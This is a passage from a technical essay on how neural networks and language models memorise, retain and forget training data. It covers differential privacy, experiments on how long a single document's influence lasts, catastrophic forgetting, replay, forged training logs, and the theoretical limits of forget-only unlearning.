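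These bounds concern groups with one example each. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) analyzes the case where the learner sees several members of a group and has to distinguish other members from a random background.

If the members are scattered around a centre in d dimensions according to a normal distribution, an accurate learner that has seen n of them must keep on the order of d/n bits of irrelevant detail. Ten examples cut the requirement to about a tenth of what it is for one. For the strings with fixed positions, the requirement falls much faster, as d/2²ⁿ, so each further example cuts it to a quarter. Each new member lets the learner rule out about half of the positions that had matched by accident. This doubles the share of truly fixed positions among those left, and the number that the learner needs to check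 is inversely proportional to the square of that share. Simple algorithms come close to both limits, so more data can replace memorisation.

The extra examples have to be different members of the group, because copies of one text give the learner no more evidence about which details matter. A larger training set also tends to add rare groups with only one example each, so collecting more data may not reduce the total memorised detail.

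### How far the argument reaches

Feldman's learner can use only the data to judge whether a single example is worth keeping. In the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that theories like this do not distinguish valid rare examples from noise and errors. A developer who could tell them apart another way, such as by having people check unusual examples, could discard the errors without losing accuracy, but would still need to keep the valid examples.

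*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) raises a stronger-sounding objection, that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation. It responds to Attias and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that for certain convex optimisation problems, every accurate learner must, on some data, produce a model from which an attacker can identify a large share of the training examples. Sefidgaran and colleagues take any such model, compress its weights into a small number of random directions, add noise and expand the result again. They prove that nobody can identify a substantial share of the training examples from this substitute without also wrongly picking out many examples from outside the training set. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) strengthens this result by showing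 that, for large training sets, an attacker who flags a given share of the training examples must flag nearly the same share of new ones, with nearly the same probability.

The two results are compatible, because "generalisation" here means the gap between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. Sefidgaran and colleagues prove that the substitute has nearly the same gap as the original, but a small gap does not imply accuracy, since a model that guesses at random has no gap. The substitute's weights can also exceed the size limit that the earlier theorem assumes. The objection therefore counts against the claim that a model must memorise to do as well on new data as on training data, but not against the claims about accuracy made by Feldman and by Brown and colleagues.

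The claim is less certain for language models. Feldman and colleagues point out that a language model is also a classifier, since it chooses the next token, and that it represents similar contexts by nearby points, which form clusters with a long tail. But the proofs by Brown and colleagues assume that groups are independent, while real texts share grammar and facts. Also, if a large language model has one bit of capacity for every 520 tokens of training text, as estimated, it cannot keep a substantial fraction of that text. Either such models are much less accurate on rare material than the best possible model, or text contains much less irreducible detail than the random strings in the theorems. The argument makes it plausible that an accurate language model keeps many rare facts, but does not show that it must be able to recite a particular forum post.

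The theorems also do not require the details to be in the weights of a neural network. The bound by Brown and colleagues covers everything the finished model contains, and one of their examples is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the training set and gives each new case the label of the most similar stored one. Deleting an example from such a model means deleting one entry. A system that kept its rare details in a database outside the weights could also satisfy the theorems.

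Forgetting any one example would also barely reduce accuracy. In the Zipf example, giving up all 8,500 single examples lowers accuracy by 7 points, but giving up one lowers it by about a thousandth of a point at most. Accuracy is a reason for developers to want models that memorise rare examples in general, but not a reason to refuse a request to delete one of them.

### Differential privacy and its price

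Developers can limit memorisation during training with a formal guarantee called differential privacy. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set V of possible models,

Pr[A(S) ∈ V] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ V] + δ

Certified unlearning uses the same inequality, but here it holds for every example before any deletion request. A model trained this way needs no further change to forget any one example, to within ε and δ.

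With ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. If a model trained without a certain photograph had a one-in-ten chance of guessing its label correctly, including the photograph could raise that chance to 74%, so the guarantee allows a good deal of label memorisation. But if a model trained without the forum post had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the woman's address, including the post could raise the chance only to about seven or eight in a billion (with a δ of about one in ten billion). The guarantee is much stronger for long, unpredictable strings than for labels.

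The usual training algorithm, DP-SGD, changes the gradient step in two ways. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each of the B examples in a batch and shortens any that is longer than a limit C. It then adds random noise to their sum:

g = (1/B) · (Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

The noise in each weight has a standard deviation of σC, where the developer chooses σ. In the two-weight model, the first gradient for item A was (−1, 0). With C = 0.5 it would become (−0.5, 0), and with σ = 0.6 the noise in each weight would have a standard deviation of 0.3, more than half the size of A's contribution. If a hundred examples in the batch pushed in the same direction, their contributions would add up to 50 while the noise stayed at 0.3. The model therefore still learns common patterns but mostly does not learn details found in only one example.

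As of 2025, the largest openly released language model trained this way from the start was Google's VaultGemma, with 1 billion weights. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,000 training steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, with σ = 0.614. If the learning rate stayed constant and nothing corrected the noise, the total noise over the whole run would have a standard deviation of about 194C in any given direction, while a single sequence contributes at most C each time it is in a batch.

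VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate, although the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies ε rises to 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, so the formal guarantee for such a document is very weak. But when Sinha and colleagues gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and compared its continuations with the next 50 tokens, they found no exact or near copies. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had produced some.

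Training with differential privacy made VaultGemma perform considerably worse. The table compares it with Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. The first three rows are benchmark scores from Sinha and colleagues. The other two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), which had the models write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check each claim against Wikipedia.

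| Percentage correct | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Claims in articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Claims in articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

VaultGemma lost most on trivia, as Feldman's theory would predict, because the answers are often facts that appear in few places. It did no better than GPT-2 XL on the science articles, although VaultGemma had probably seen those articles and Wikipedia's editors wrote them after GPT-2 XL's training had ended. But not all of the loss comes from missing rare details. VaultGemma also did worse than GPT-2 XL at choosing plausible continuations, which depends more on general patterns, so the noise and the shortened gradients probably hurt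 ordinary learning too. Gemma 3 also had different training data and a newer training method. Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's data but has about twice as many weights, got 49.4% and 50.3% of its claims right on the two sets of articles. VaultGemma's scores reflect current methods of private training, and better methods may recover some of the loss.

Ramesh and colleagues also measured how often a fact must recur before a privately trained model learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, in 15 passes through the data. Without noise, a pre-trained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in total, and at ε = 13 or below it did not learn even facts that appeared that often. The exact thresholds apply only to this small experiment, since the same noise matters less in larger batches.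 Private training also spread probability over more possible next tokens, and the models stated more falsehoods instead of just leaving out what they had not learned.

The loss of accuracy is greater for groups of people with fewer examples. In one of Feldman's calculations, a learner with ten possible labels may memorise each label only to a degree of 0.5, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.8. This limit adds 1.5 percentage points of error for a population with 50,000 examples and 3.5 points for an otherwise similar population with 10,000.

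Some developers apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune an existing model on sensitive data. This takes less computation, but it protects only the new data. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-J in this way, the amount it retained from articles in its original training data did not differ significantly from that of a model fine-tuned without noise. Sensitive data memorised before fine-tuning may also survive.

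## What later training overwrites and what survives it

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add. They first trained it on 17 sums involving 1, such as 3 + 1, until it got them all right, and then on 17 sums involving 2. After one round of training on the new sums, the network could no longer do the old ones. Its answers even got worse for 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

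They then copied a memory experiment in which people learn a list of paired items, then a second list that pairs the same cues with different answers. People could still recall about half of the old answers after practicing the second list. After the same amount of practice, the network could produce almost none of them, and it tended to give the new answer when asked for the old one. A network trained on both lists at once learned them easily. Roger Ratcliff found the same kind of forgetting in networks of various types and sizes. French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) notes that these two papers generally get the credit for bringing the problem to researchers' attention.

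Networks forget easily, but nobody can make one forget on request, because overwriting is a side effect of learning something else. How much of an old item it destroys depends on how far the new training moves the weights that the item relies on. That distance depends on how much the old and new material overlap, how large the training steps are, and how much unused capacity the network has. A developer can change the step size or use a bigger network, but this affects everything the network has learned, not just the item to be removed.

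Overlap differs from item to item, as it did for B and C in the two-weight model. In a real model, a developer could try to predict which facts a planned round of training would damage. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried this on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. For each fact they tracked the margin, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong one. They made small changes to the weights at the start of training and used the results to predict how other small changes would affect the margins. These predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.974 to 0.998. But five predictions of forgetting based on the same measurements failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any on which they had tested the method.

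One method can still guarantee that some facts will probably survive later training. The guarantee covers facts that have a large margin and whose sensitivity to nudges changed little in a trial run, and it held in all 112 conditions tested. But most of the facts without a guarantee survived too, so a developer can use the method to identify facts that are fairly safe, but not to predict which facts the training will remove.

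### How long one document lasts

To find out what a single document adds to a model, a researcher needs the same model trained without it. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used the Allen Institute for AI's language model OLMo 2 1B as this control, so they had to train only one model themselves. The institute had trained OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens and then, in a second stage, on another 50 billion, and had published the data, their order and many intermediate versions of the model. Banaei and colleagues repeated the second stage with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced about 0.2% of the chunks of text with documents of their own.

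The documents were mainly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Banaei and colleagues arranged them in 7,814 pairs, matched by source, length and how well the model could already predict them. A coin flip decided which document of each pair went into the training data. If ℓ is a model's average log-probability per token on a document, the effect of inclusion is the average over all pairs of

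[ℓ_new(included) − ℓ_control(included)] − [ℓ_new(left out) − ℓ_control(left out)]

The second bracket is necessary because the new model also improved on documents it had never seen. It gained 0.042 nats per token on arXiv papers left out of the inserted text, since 90% of that text came from other arXiv papers. Including a paper added only another 0.023 nats per token. So most of the new model's advantage on an included paper came from similar papers, and a model retrained without that one paper would keep that part of the advantage.

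The main result comes from 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before, with one document from each pair inserted into the training data once. To check this, Banaei and colleagues searched the earlier training data for shared passages of 40 words or more. On average, a single exposure increased a document's log-probability by 0.0221 nats per token, which makes each token about 2% more probable. For a document of 1,000 tokens, the total is 22 nats, enough for the model to compress the document into a file 32 bits shorter.

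The included document gained more than its left-out partner in 85% of pairs, but the size of the difference varied widely. Even with the control model for comparison, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of the left-out documents identified only 3.8% of the included ones, or 8.8% with a more refined score. Short StackExchange posts were much easier to identify, and a threshold set for them alone caught 52%. Evidence adds up quickly across a collection of documents, so 13 matched pairs would be enough to detect the effect four times out of five.

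These figures describe the model at the end of the stage. Banaei and colleagues also tested every document on the versions saved after each 1,000 updates. A document's effect stayed at zero until its turn came, then jumped, and then shrank. Both models trained on identical data after that point, so the control was not catching up. Later training was overwriting what the new model had learned from the document. The average effect, as a share of its peak, fell as follows:

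| Updates since the document | Share of the peak remaining |
|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 68% |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 39% |
| 12,000 to 16,000 | 19% |

Each update used about 2 million tokens, so about a fifth of the effect was left after 25 to 34 billion tokens of other text. The true share is somewhat lower because the first version saved after an insertion came an average of 495 updates later, when some of the effect had already gone.

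The loss slowed. Had it continued at the pace between the first two rows of the table, only about 9% would have remained by the last row. This is probably partly because the learning rate fell steadily to zero over the stage, so later steps changed the weights less.

The falling learning rate also hides the forgetting in the finished model. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates had an average peak effect of 0.0843 nats per token and kept 21% of it, while those inserted after update 20,000 reached only 0.0217 but kept 82%. Both groups ended at about 0.018, so someone who tested only the final version might conclude that the model had forgotten nothing. The model learned more from the early documents because they arrived when the steps were large, then lost more because a long period of training followed. The two effects cancel only because of this particular schedule. A document's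 position also determined what other data surrounded it, and the experiment could not separate the effect of that data from the effect of the learning rate.

The result seems to conflict with the finding that other data hardly disturbed rare memorised sequences in Pythia. But Eichin and colleagues chose those sequences because the model could recite them, so their sample contained only sequences that had survived. The documents in OLMo 2 were chosen by coin flip, and the typical one lost most of its effect.

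### Repetition and post-training

Repeating a document increased its effect nearly in proportion to the number of copies. For arXiv papers, the effect was 0.023 nats per token with one copy, 0.080 with four, 0.328 with sixteen and 0.726 with 32, the most that Banaei and colleagues tried. At 32 copies, the average token was about twice as probable as it would otherwise have been. The chance of identifying a single paper, with 1% false alarms, rose from 6% for one copy to 41% for four and 79% for eight. These estimates are rough because each came from about 100 pairs. The spacing of the copies made little difference to the effect at the end of training, which was 0.076 for four copies packed into 1% of the run and 0.080 for four spread over all of it.

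Developers usually train a model for several more rounds, called post-training, before releasing it. OLMo 2's rounds were fine-tuning on example answers, training on people's or models' preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction-following tasks. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the full official post-training. The average effect of one exposure fell to 70% of its pre-post-training value after the first round, rose to 90% after the second, and was 89% in the version that corresponds to the released chat model.

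One likely reason is that post-training used lower learning rates. The first round started at less than half the rate of the 50-billion-token stage, and the other two used far lower rates still. The average effect barely changed, but the correlation between a pair's effect before and after post-training was only 0.32, so some documents became harder to detect and others easier. A developer therefore can't rely on post-training to remove a particular document.

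The experiment covers one fairly small model and a short final part of its training. Banaei and colleagues could not afford to repeat training on the first 4 trillion tokens, where there was far more time for later training to overwrite what the model had learned.

### Early text, late text and larger training sets

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment over all of training. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights from scratch and inserted book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts into the data. Each text appeared a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 256.

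In six runs with the smaller model and 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. The finished model had not memorised the texts when all the copies came in the first quarter, but when they came in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model that had seen the same copies spread over the whole run. In the saved versions of these models, memorisation of the texts with 256 copies rose while the copies kept coming, peaked when they stopped, and then declined.

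In OLMo 2, by contrast, early and late documents ended up level. The learning rate probably accounts for much of the difference. In Hubble it fell only to a tenth of its maximum, so most of the 36,000 updates after a model had seen the texts in the first quarter of training took fairly large steps. The measures also differed. Banaei and colleagues looked for small changes in probability, while many of the Hubble tests checked whether the model could complete a text or pick the right version of it. A model can fail those tests even if the text has slightly changed it. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorised.

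Wei and colleagues also compared training sets of different sizes. The inserted texts totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of a 100-billion-token set and 0.016% of a 500-billion-token set. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-weight model memorised less from the larger set on nearly every test. Overwriting could explain this. A text with 256 copies appears about once every 190 updates in the shorter run and about once every 930 in the longer one, so other data has more time to undo each copy's effect. The larger set also contains more material competing for the same weights. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend using larger training sets and placing sensitive text early to reduce memorisation.

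A larger model counteracts this. Wei and colleagues compared two model sizes, both trained on 500 billion tokens, by testing whether the loss could distinguish passages they had inserted from little-read books from those they had left out. The score below is the chance that a random inserted passage has a lower loss than a random left-out one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Copies of the passage | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
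|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The smaller model needed 64 copies to reach the score that the larger one reached with 16. For a text that appeared once, the loss was almost useless as a test in both models. Tests on OLMo 2 that did not use a second model for comparison also did little better than guessing.

### Spare capacity and replay

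A model with no capacity left can learn something new only by forgetting something it already knows. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, showed this with models of 6 million weights, which at 3.6 bits per weight could hold less than 3 megabytes. They trained the models mostly on English, then taught them Spanish while penalizing them for getting worse at English. A model that had seen 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without losing English, but one that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight lost some English with every improvement in Spanish. Among models that started out equally good at English, the larger ones forgot less.

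Spare capacity did not protect anything by itself. Without the penalty, every model learned Spanish to the required standard, but with severe forgetting.

It is unclear how much a shortage of room matters in large models. OLMo 2 1B had already seen about 4,000 tokens per weight when the 50-billion-token stage began, so it may also have been short of room, and Banaei and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the effects of the shortage and the overlap. Marek and colleagues inferred how full their models were from size and length of training rather than measuring it.

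The penalty they used is a form of replay, which means continuing to train on old material alongside the new. The total loss is

(loss on the new text) + λ · (average of D over the replayed text)

D = Σᵥ p_old(v) · ln [p_old(v) / p_current(v)]

Here v runs over all possible next tokens, p_old is the probability that a frozen copy of the model from before the new training gives, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the current model predicts exactly what the old one did. If the old model gave "Lima" a probability of 0.9 and the current one gives it 0.6, and both give the rest to the same single alternative, D is 0.23.

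Replay normally requires the old training data, which may be enormous or secret, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million weights on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding numbers but keeping only the last three digits of the result. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy on each earlier task collapsed, much as McCloskey and Cohen had seen. In a second run, they had the model generate examples of the tasks it already knew before each new task and mixed these into the training, and it forgot none of the earlier tasks.

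The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. The model wrote texts that resembled ordinary training data when given only the marker that opens a document. These included the start of a report on a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a piece of Python code. Marek and colleagues then trained the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Ordinary training made it worse at science and general-knowledge questions. When they added the penalty on the model's own texts, it learned Verilog and got almost no worse at those questions.

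How they used the replayed text mattered. They also tried documents from the training data of another model, OLMo 3, because Meta has not released Llama's. With the penalty, these documents worked as well as Llama's own texts. But when they trained Llama to predict the OLMo 3 documents, it forgot more than it did without replay, possibly because it had a second unfamiliar collection to learn.

Lowering the learning rate also reduces forgetting, but only down to a point, and at low rates each halving doubles the number of steps needed to learn the new material. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high rate and finish much sooner without the forgetting that a high rate normally causes. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 50 million weights and only one new task, so replay may work less well over a long series of tasks.

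Replay gives a developer a good deal of control over what a model keeps, but much less over what it loses. Leaving an item out of the replayed text removes its protection, but the item disappears only if the new training happens to disturb it. Replaying the model's own texts could even protect something a person wants removed. If a model sometimes writes out a memorised address, the address can turn up in the replayed text, and the penalty then holds its probability in place.

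### Facts a model can no longer use

So far, forgetting has mostly meant a lower probability for some text. People who use a model care about whether it can answer a question, which that probability doesn't always show. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, twenty invented facts one after another. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a small adapter and merged it into the model's weights before starting on the next.

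The experiment compared two ways of teaching a model a fact. In the first, the model trained repeatedly on the same statement in two formats. In the second, it trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. The model was then tested on new questions, some about the fact itself and others that required applying it, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

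After training on all twenty facts, the model taught by repetition correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first nineteen, while the model taught with varied examples correctly answered 46%. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 3% and 37%.

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether a model retains a fact better when it learns from varied examples. They taught the model a first fact in one of the two ways, then ten more facts in either the same way or the other. The table shows the percentage of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly.

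| | Later facts taught by repetition | Later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| First fact taught by repetition | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| First fact taught with varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Whether the first fact survived depended almost entirely on how the later facts were taught. How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference. The reason may again be how far the weights moved, because 24 steps on one sentence change them more than 24 steps on different sentences, and O'Neill and colleagues did not hold the size of the change constant.

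Another experiment tried to reduce overlap with a penalty that pushed each new adapter to respond to different directions in the model's activations from the earlier ones. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), the penalty lowered the average from 0.0076 to 0.0029. Accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts hardly changed, at 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without. The adapters had overlapped very little to begin with, so this is weak evidence against overlap as a cause of interference in general. It does show that keeping adapters apart in this sense is not enough to stop them interfering.

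O'Neill and colleagues also looked at facts the model seemed to have forgotten. For each fact, they tracked the log-probability of one standard statement of it, scaled so that 0 is the value in the original model and 1 is the value just after the model learned the fact. In 54 cases across three runs of the repetition method, the model ended up failing every question about a fact, but the statements still kept a median of 69% of their gain in log-probability.

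Of the model's 327 wrong answers, 225 contained something from a fact it had learned later. McCloskey and Cohen's network had likewise given answers from the second list when asked for the first. Newer facts seem to have replaced older ones in the model's answers, while much of what it had learned about the older ones stayed in the weights.

Some of the model's failures may also reflect general damage to its ability to answer questions. Even after twenty facts were taught with varied examples, its average score on an unrelated set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting tasks fell from 81% to 62%. The log-probability of a single statement is also indirect evidence. It could stay high because the wording is still familiar, and O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover the lost facts.

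A raised log-probability can still be a problem for someone who has asked for deletion. Suppose later training has left a model unable to answer when asked for the woman's address. A person with a list of possible addresses and access to the model's probabilities could still score each address in a sentence with her name. If the true address has kept most of the log-probability it gained in earlier training, it may well score highest.

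## Why the trained weights do not say what to remove

Later training does not reliably remove a particular text, so a developer who has to delete the forum post with the woman's address will want to change the weights deliberately. With only the finished model and the post, the developer can compute the probability the model gives the post and the direction in which a small change to the weights would lower it. But to match a model retrained without the post, the developer would need to know what weights that retraining would produce, and in general cannot work them out from these.

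### Different data can give the same weights

The finished weights are the starting weights plus every update made during training, and nobody can recover the terms of a sum from its total. In the two-weight model, three steps on item A took the first weight through 0.5 and 0.75 to 0.875. Training instead on a batch of two other items with the same input, (1, 0), but targets of 0.5 and 1.5 would take the first weight through the same values, because the average of their errors always equals the error that A would have had. Even someone who had all the intermediate weights could not tell whether A was in the data.

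Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, used this to object to a common definition of unlearning, under which a model has forgotten an example if training without it could have produced the same weights. By that definition, the two-weight model has forgotten A before anyone changes it. They compare the model to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend asks for her brick back and another has lent an identical one that is still unused, the builder can return the spare and leave the castle alone.

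Exact unlearning is a stricter standard, but it depends on how often a procedure would produce each possible model, which nobody can observe from one finished model.

A log of the training run does not settle whether a model was trained on a particular example, because the log can be faked. Thudi and colleagues considered a log that lists the batch used at each step and the resulting weights. An auditor reruns each step and accepts it if the new weights are within a small tolerance of the logged ones. A dishonest developer could replace every logged batch that contained the unwanted example with another batch that gives almost the same update, which Thudi and colleagues call forging. Forging is easier with large batches, because averaging over more examples makes the updates from different batches more alike. If single examples' updates have a total variance of σ², the chance that a batch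 of b examples gives an update further than ε from the average is at most σ²/(bε²).

They tried it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. To replace a training step that had used the unwanted picture, they drew random batches without it and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With 1,000 pictures per batch, the new weights were about a millionth away from the logged ones. The distance stayed below one ten-thousandth even when they drew all the replacements from just 1,000 pictures.

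Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, replied that good forgeries are extremely rare. At the first step of the two-weight model, a single replacement for A must have the gradient (−1, 0). This means that an item with target y must have the input (1/y, 0). Such items form a thin curve in the space of all possible items, and one chosen at random will almost never lie close to it. For fairly general models, under some assumptions, Dixit and colleagues proved that the volume of examples whose gradients match to within ε shrinks at least as fast as

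ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values in an example and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which the example can change with little effect on its gradient. In linear regression r is 2. With 784 values per example, as in the pictures of digits, halving a small tolerance would therefore divide this bound by 2³⁹¹. They extended the result to batches. A forger would have to use very unusual examples, which an auditor could look for. Dixit and colleagues also cite work by Suliman and colleagues, who found that forged batches typically cause larger errors than the ordinary randomness of training does.

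So an auditor with a strict tolerance has a fair chance of catching a forged log, but that doesn't help someone who has only the weights. Even if only one data set could have produced those exact weights, nobody knows how to work out which one it was. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a claim to have unlearned something can only be about the procedure the developer ran, and that someone other than the developer has to check it. This applies to certified methods too, because their proofs hold only if the developer used the certified algorithm. Cryptographic techniques could let an outsider confirm which data went into a calculation, but a developer could still run the calculation on forged batches, so there would also have to be rules about where the data may come from.

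### Information that training discards

Even an honest developer who doesn't need to prove anything may be unable to find the right weights. Suppose the two-weight model's data contain item A either once or twice, just as the woman's address might appear only in the forum post or in a public register too. Training takes the weights to (1, 0) either way. If someone then asks to delete one copy of A, the first weight should become 0 if there was one copy and stay at 1 if there were two. The model and the request are identical in both cases, so any procedure that uses only those gets at least one case wrong.

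*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies forget-only unlearning, in which the deletion procedure receives only the trained model and the forget set. In one example, a learner sees numbers labelled negative or positive, and every number labelled positive is larger than every number labelled negative. The learner keeps only the smallest number labelled positive and uses it as the threshold for classifying new numbers.

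If the positive numbers are 3, 5 and 9, the model is 3, the smallest of them. If they are 3, 8 and 9, the model is also 3. Deleting the 3 should change the model to 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, but training discarded the 5 and the 8. A forget-only procedure can return 5, return 8 or choose at random.

Choosing at random does not satisfy the definition of certified unlearning either, unless ε is large. A procedure could make its results indistinguishable by always returning the same useless model, so Radić and colleagues also require it to leave a model nearly unchanged when the forget set is empty. Suppose it leaves the model unchanged 99% of the time when the forget set is empty. The definition compares the procedure's results with what it returns for the retrained model and an empty forget set, which is 5 at least 99% of the time for the first data set and 8 at least 99% of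 the time for the second. But the procedure has to treat the two data sets alike, and it cannot return each number more than half of the time. For at least one data set, the probability of a wrong answer is 0.5 or more when it should be at most 0.01. With δ at zero, e^ε must be at least 50, so ε must be at least 3.9. If the procedure never changes a model when there is nothing to delete, no finite ε is large enough.

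Their general theorem covers any number of data sets that all train to the same model but give clearly different models once the same examples are gone. With N such data sets, ε must be at least about ln N for a procedure that is reasonably faithful on empty requests, and it grows without limit as the procedure becomes more faithful. (They state the theorem with a related measure, the Rényi divergence.)

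Many standard methods have such collisions, in which two datasets give the same result but should give different results after the same deletion. The numbers −10, 0, 0, 0 have the median 0, and so do −10, −10, 10, 10. After one −10 is removed from each, the first median is still 0 but the second is 10. For a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, the correct results after a single deletion can be arbitrarily far apart. Collisions also arise whenever a learner picks the rule with the fewest errors from a family in which a limited number of examples can single out any rule. If most of the data point to one rule, the learner chooses it whatever the remaining few examples are. If that majority is then deleted, the correct result depends entirely on the remaining examples, which left no trace in the model.

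These results cover the worst case, and some requests are easier. A procedure can delete the 9 from 3, 5 and 9 without further information, because removing a number above the threshold never changes the threshold. Radić and colleagues argue that forget-only methods that work in practice have usually had an easy request like this one, a model that one example hardly affects, some substitute for the retained data, or a weaker goal than matching the retrained model.

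### Forgetting on request takes more memory

The threshold learner could prepare for one deletion by keeping its two smallest positive numbers. To be ready for any m deletions, it would have to keep the m + 1 smallest. Radić and colleagues proved that no forget-only method can do much better. For n training examples from a range of N possible numbers, the ordinary model carries log(N/n) bits of information about the data on their test distribution. Supporting up to m deletions, where m is at most half of n, takes at least

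m · [log(N/n) − β · log(N/n − 1) − h(β)]

bits, where β limits how often the procedure may return the wrong threshold, and h(β) = −β log β − (1 − β) log(1 − β).

If a training set has 1,000 examples, one drawn at random from each of 1,000 blocks of 1,024 numbers, the threshold alone contains 10 bits of information. A model that supports any 100 deletions without error must contain at least 1,000 bits, and allowing one wrong answer in a hundred only lowers this to 982. Simply keeping the 101 smallest positive numbers takes about 1,010 bits, which is close to the minimum.

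The proof uses a series of m possible requests. The first leaves one positive number as the smallest, the second leaves the next one, and so on. A model that can answer every request must contain all m numbers in some form. Only one request will ever arrive, but the model must be able to answer all of them because nobody knows in advance which one it will be.

Paradoxically, a model that can forget on request has to store more information about its training data than a model that only has to predict. It needs other people's data in order to remove one person's. This extra information doesn't have to be in the weights. If the developer has the retained set in a file, she can look up the next smallest number there without making the model larger.

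Another of their examples is closer to a neural network. Ridge regression fits a linear model with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, much like weight decay. Suppose each example belongs to one category and has the label +1 or −1. The weight for each category is then

(sum of its labels) / (number of its examples + λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If every category has as many examples labelled +1 as −1, all the weights are zero, however many examples there are. With λ = 1, deleting a +1 example from a category with one of each label should change the weight to −0.5. In a category with three of each, it should change the weight to about −0.17. The trained model contains no information about the counts, so a forget-only procedure cannot choose between these values. Supporting exact deletion of even a single example requires about 0.2 extra bits per training example in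 this case, or some 1,600 bits for 8,000 examples.

Large language models already hold a lot of detail about their training data, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether a deletion procedure could use it. There is little reason to expect it to be the detail that deletion needs, because training keeps what lowers the loss, while deleting the forum post correctly depends on facts such as whether the address had a second source. Once a model predicts the address almost perfectly, a second source hardly changes its weights. Nobody has yet calculated these bounds for a modern network, so they don't show how much extra memory a real language model would need.

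### A perfect fit gives no reason to move

Even if the developer has the retained set, more training on it may remove nothing, as the two-weight model showed with item B. The same is true of C once the model has learned both A and C. The error on C is already zero at the weights (1, −0.75), so training on C alone never moves them to (0, 0), the weights of the retrained model.

The same happens in any overparameterised model, meaning one with enough weights to fit all its training data exactly in many different ways. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) points out that earlier work counted a deletion as successful if the resulting weights minimised the loss on the retained set. An overparameterised model may meet this condition before the deletion begins. Methods that follow or reverse loss gradients also fail, because the error on A is zero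 too and the gradient of the loss on A therefore gives no direction in which to raise that loss.

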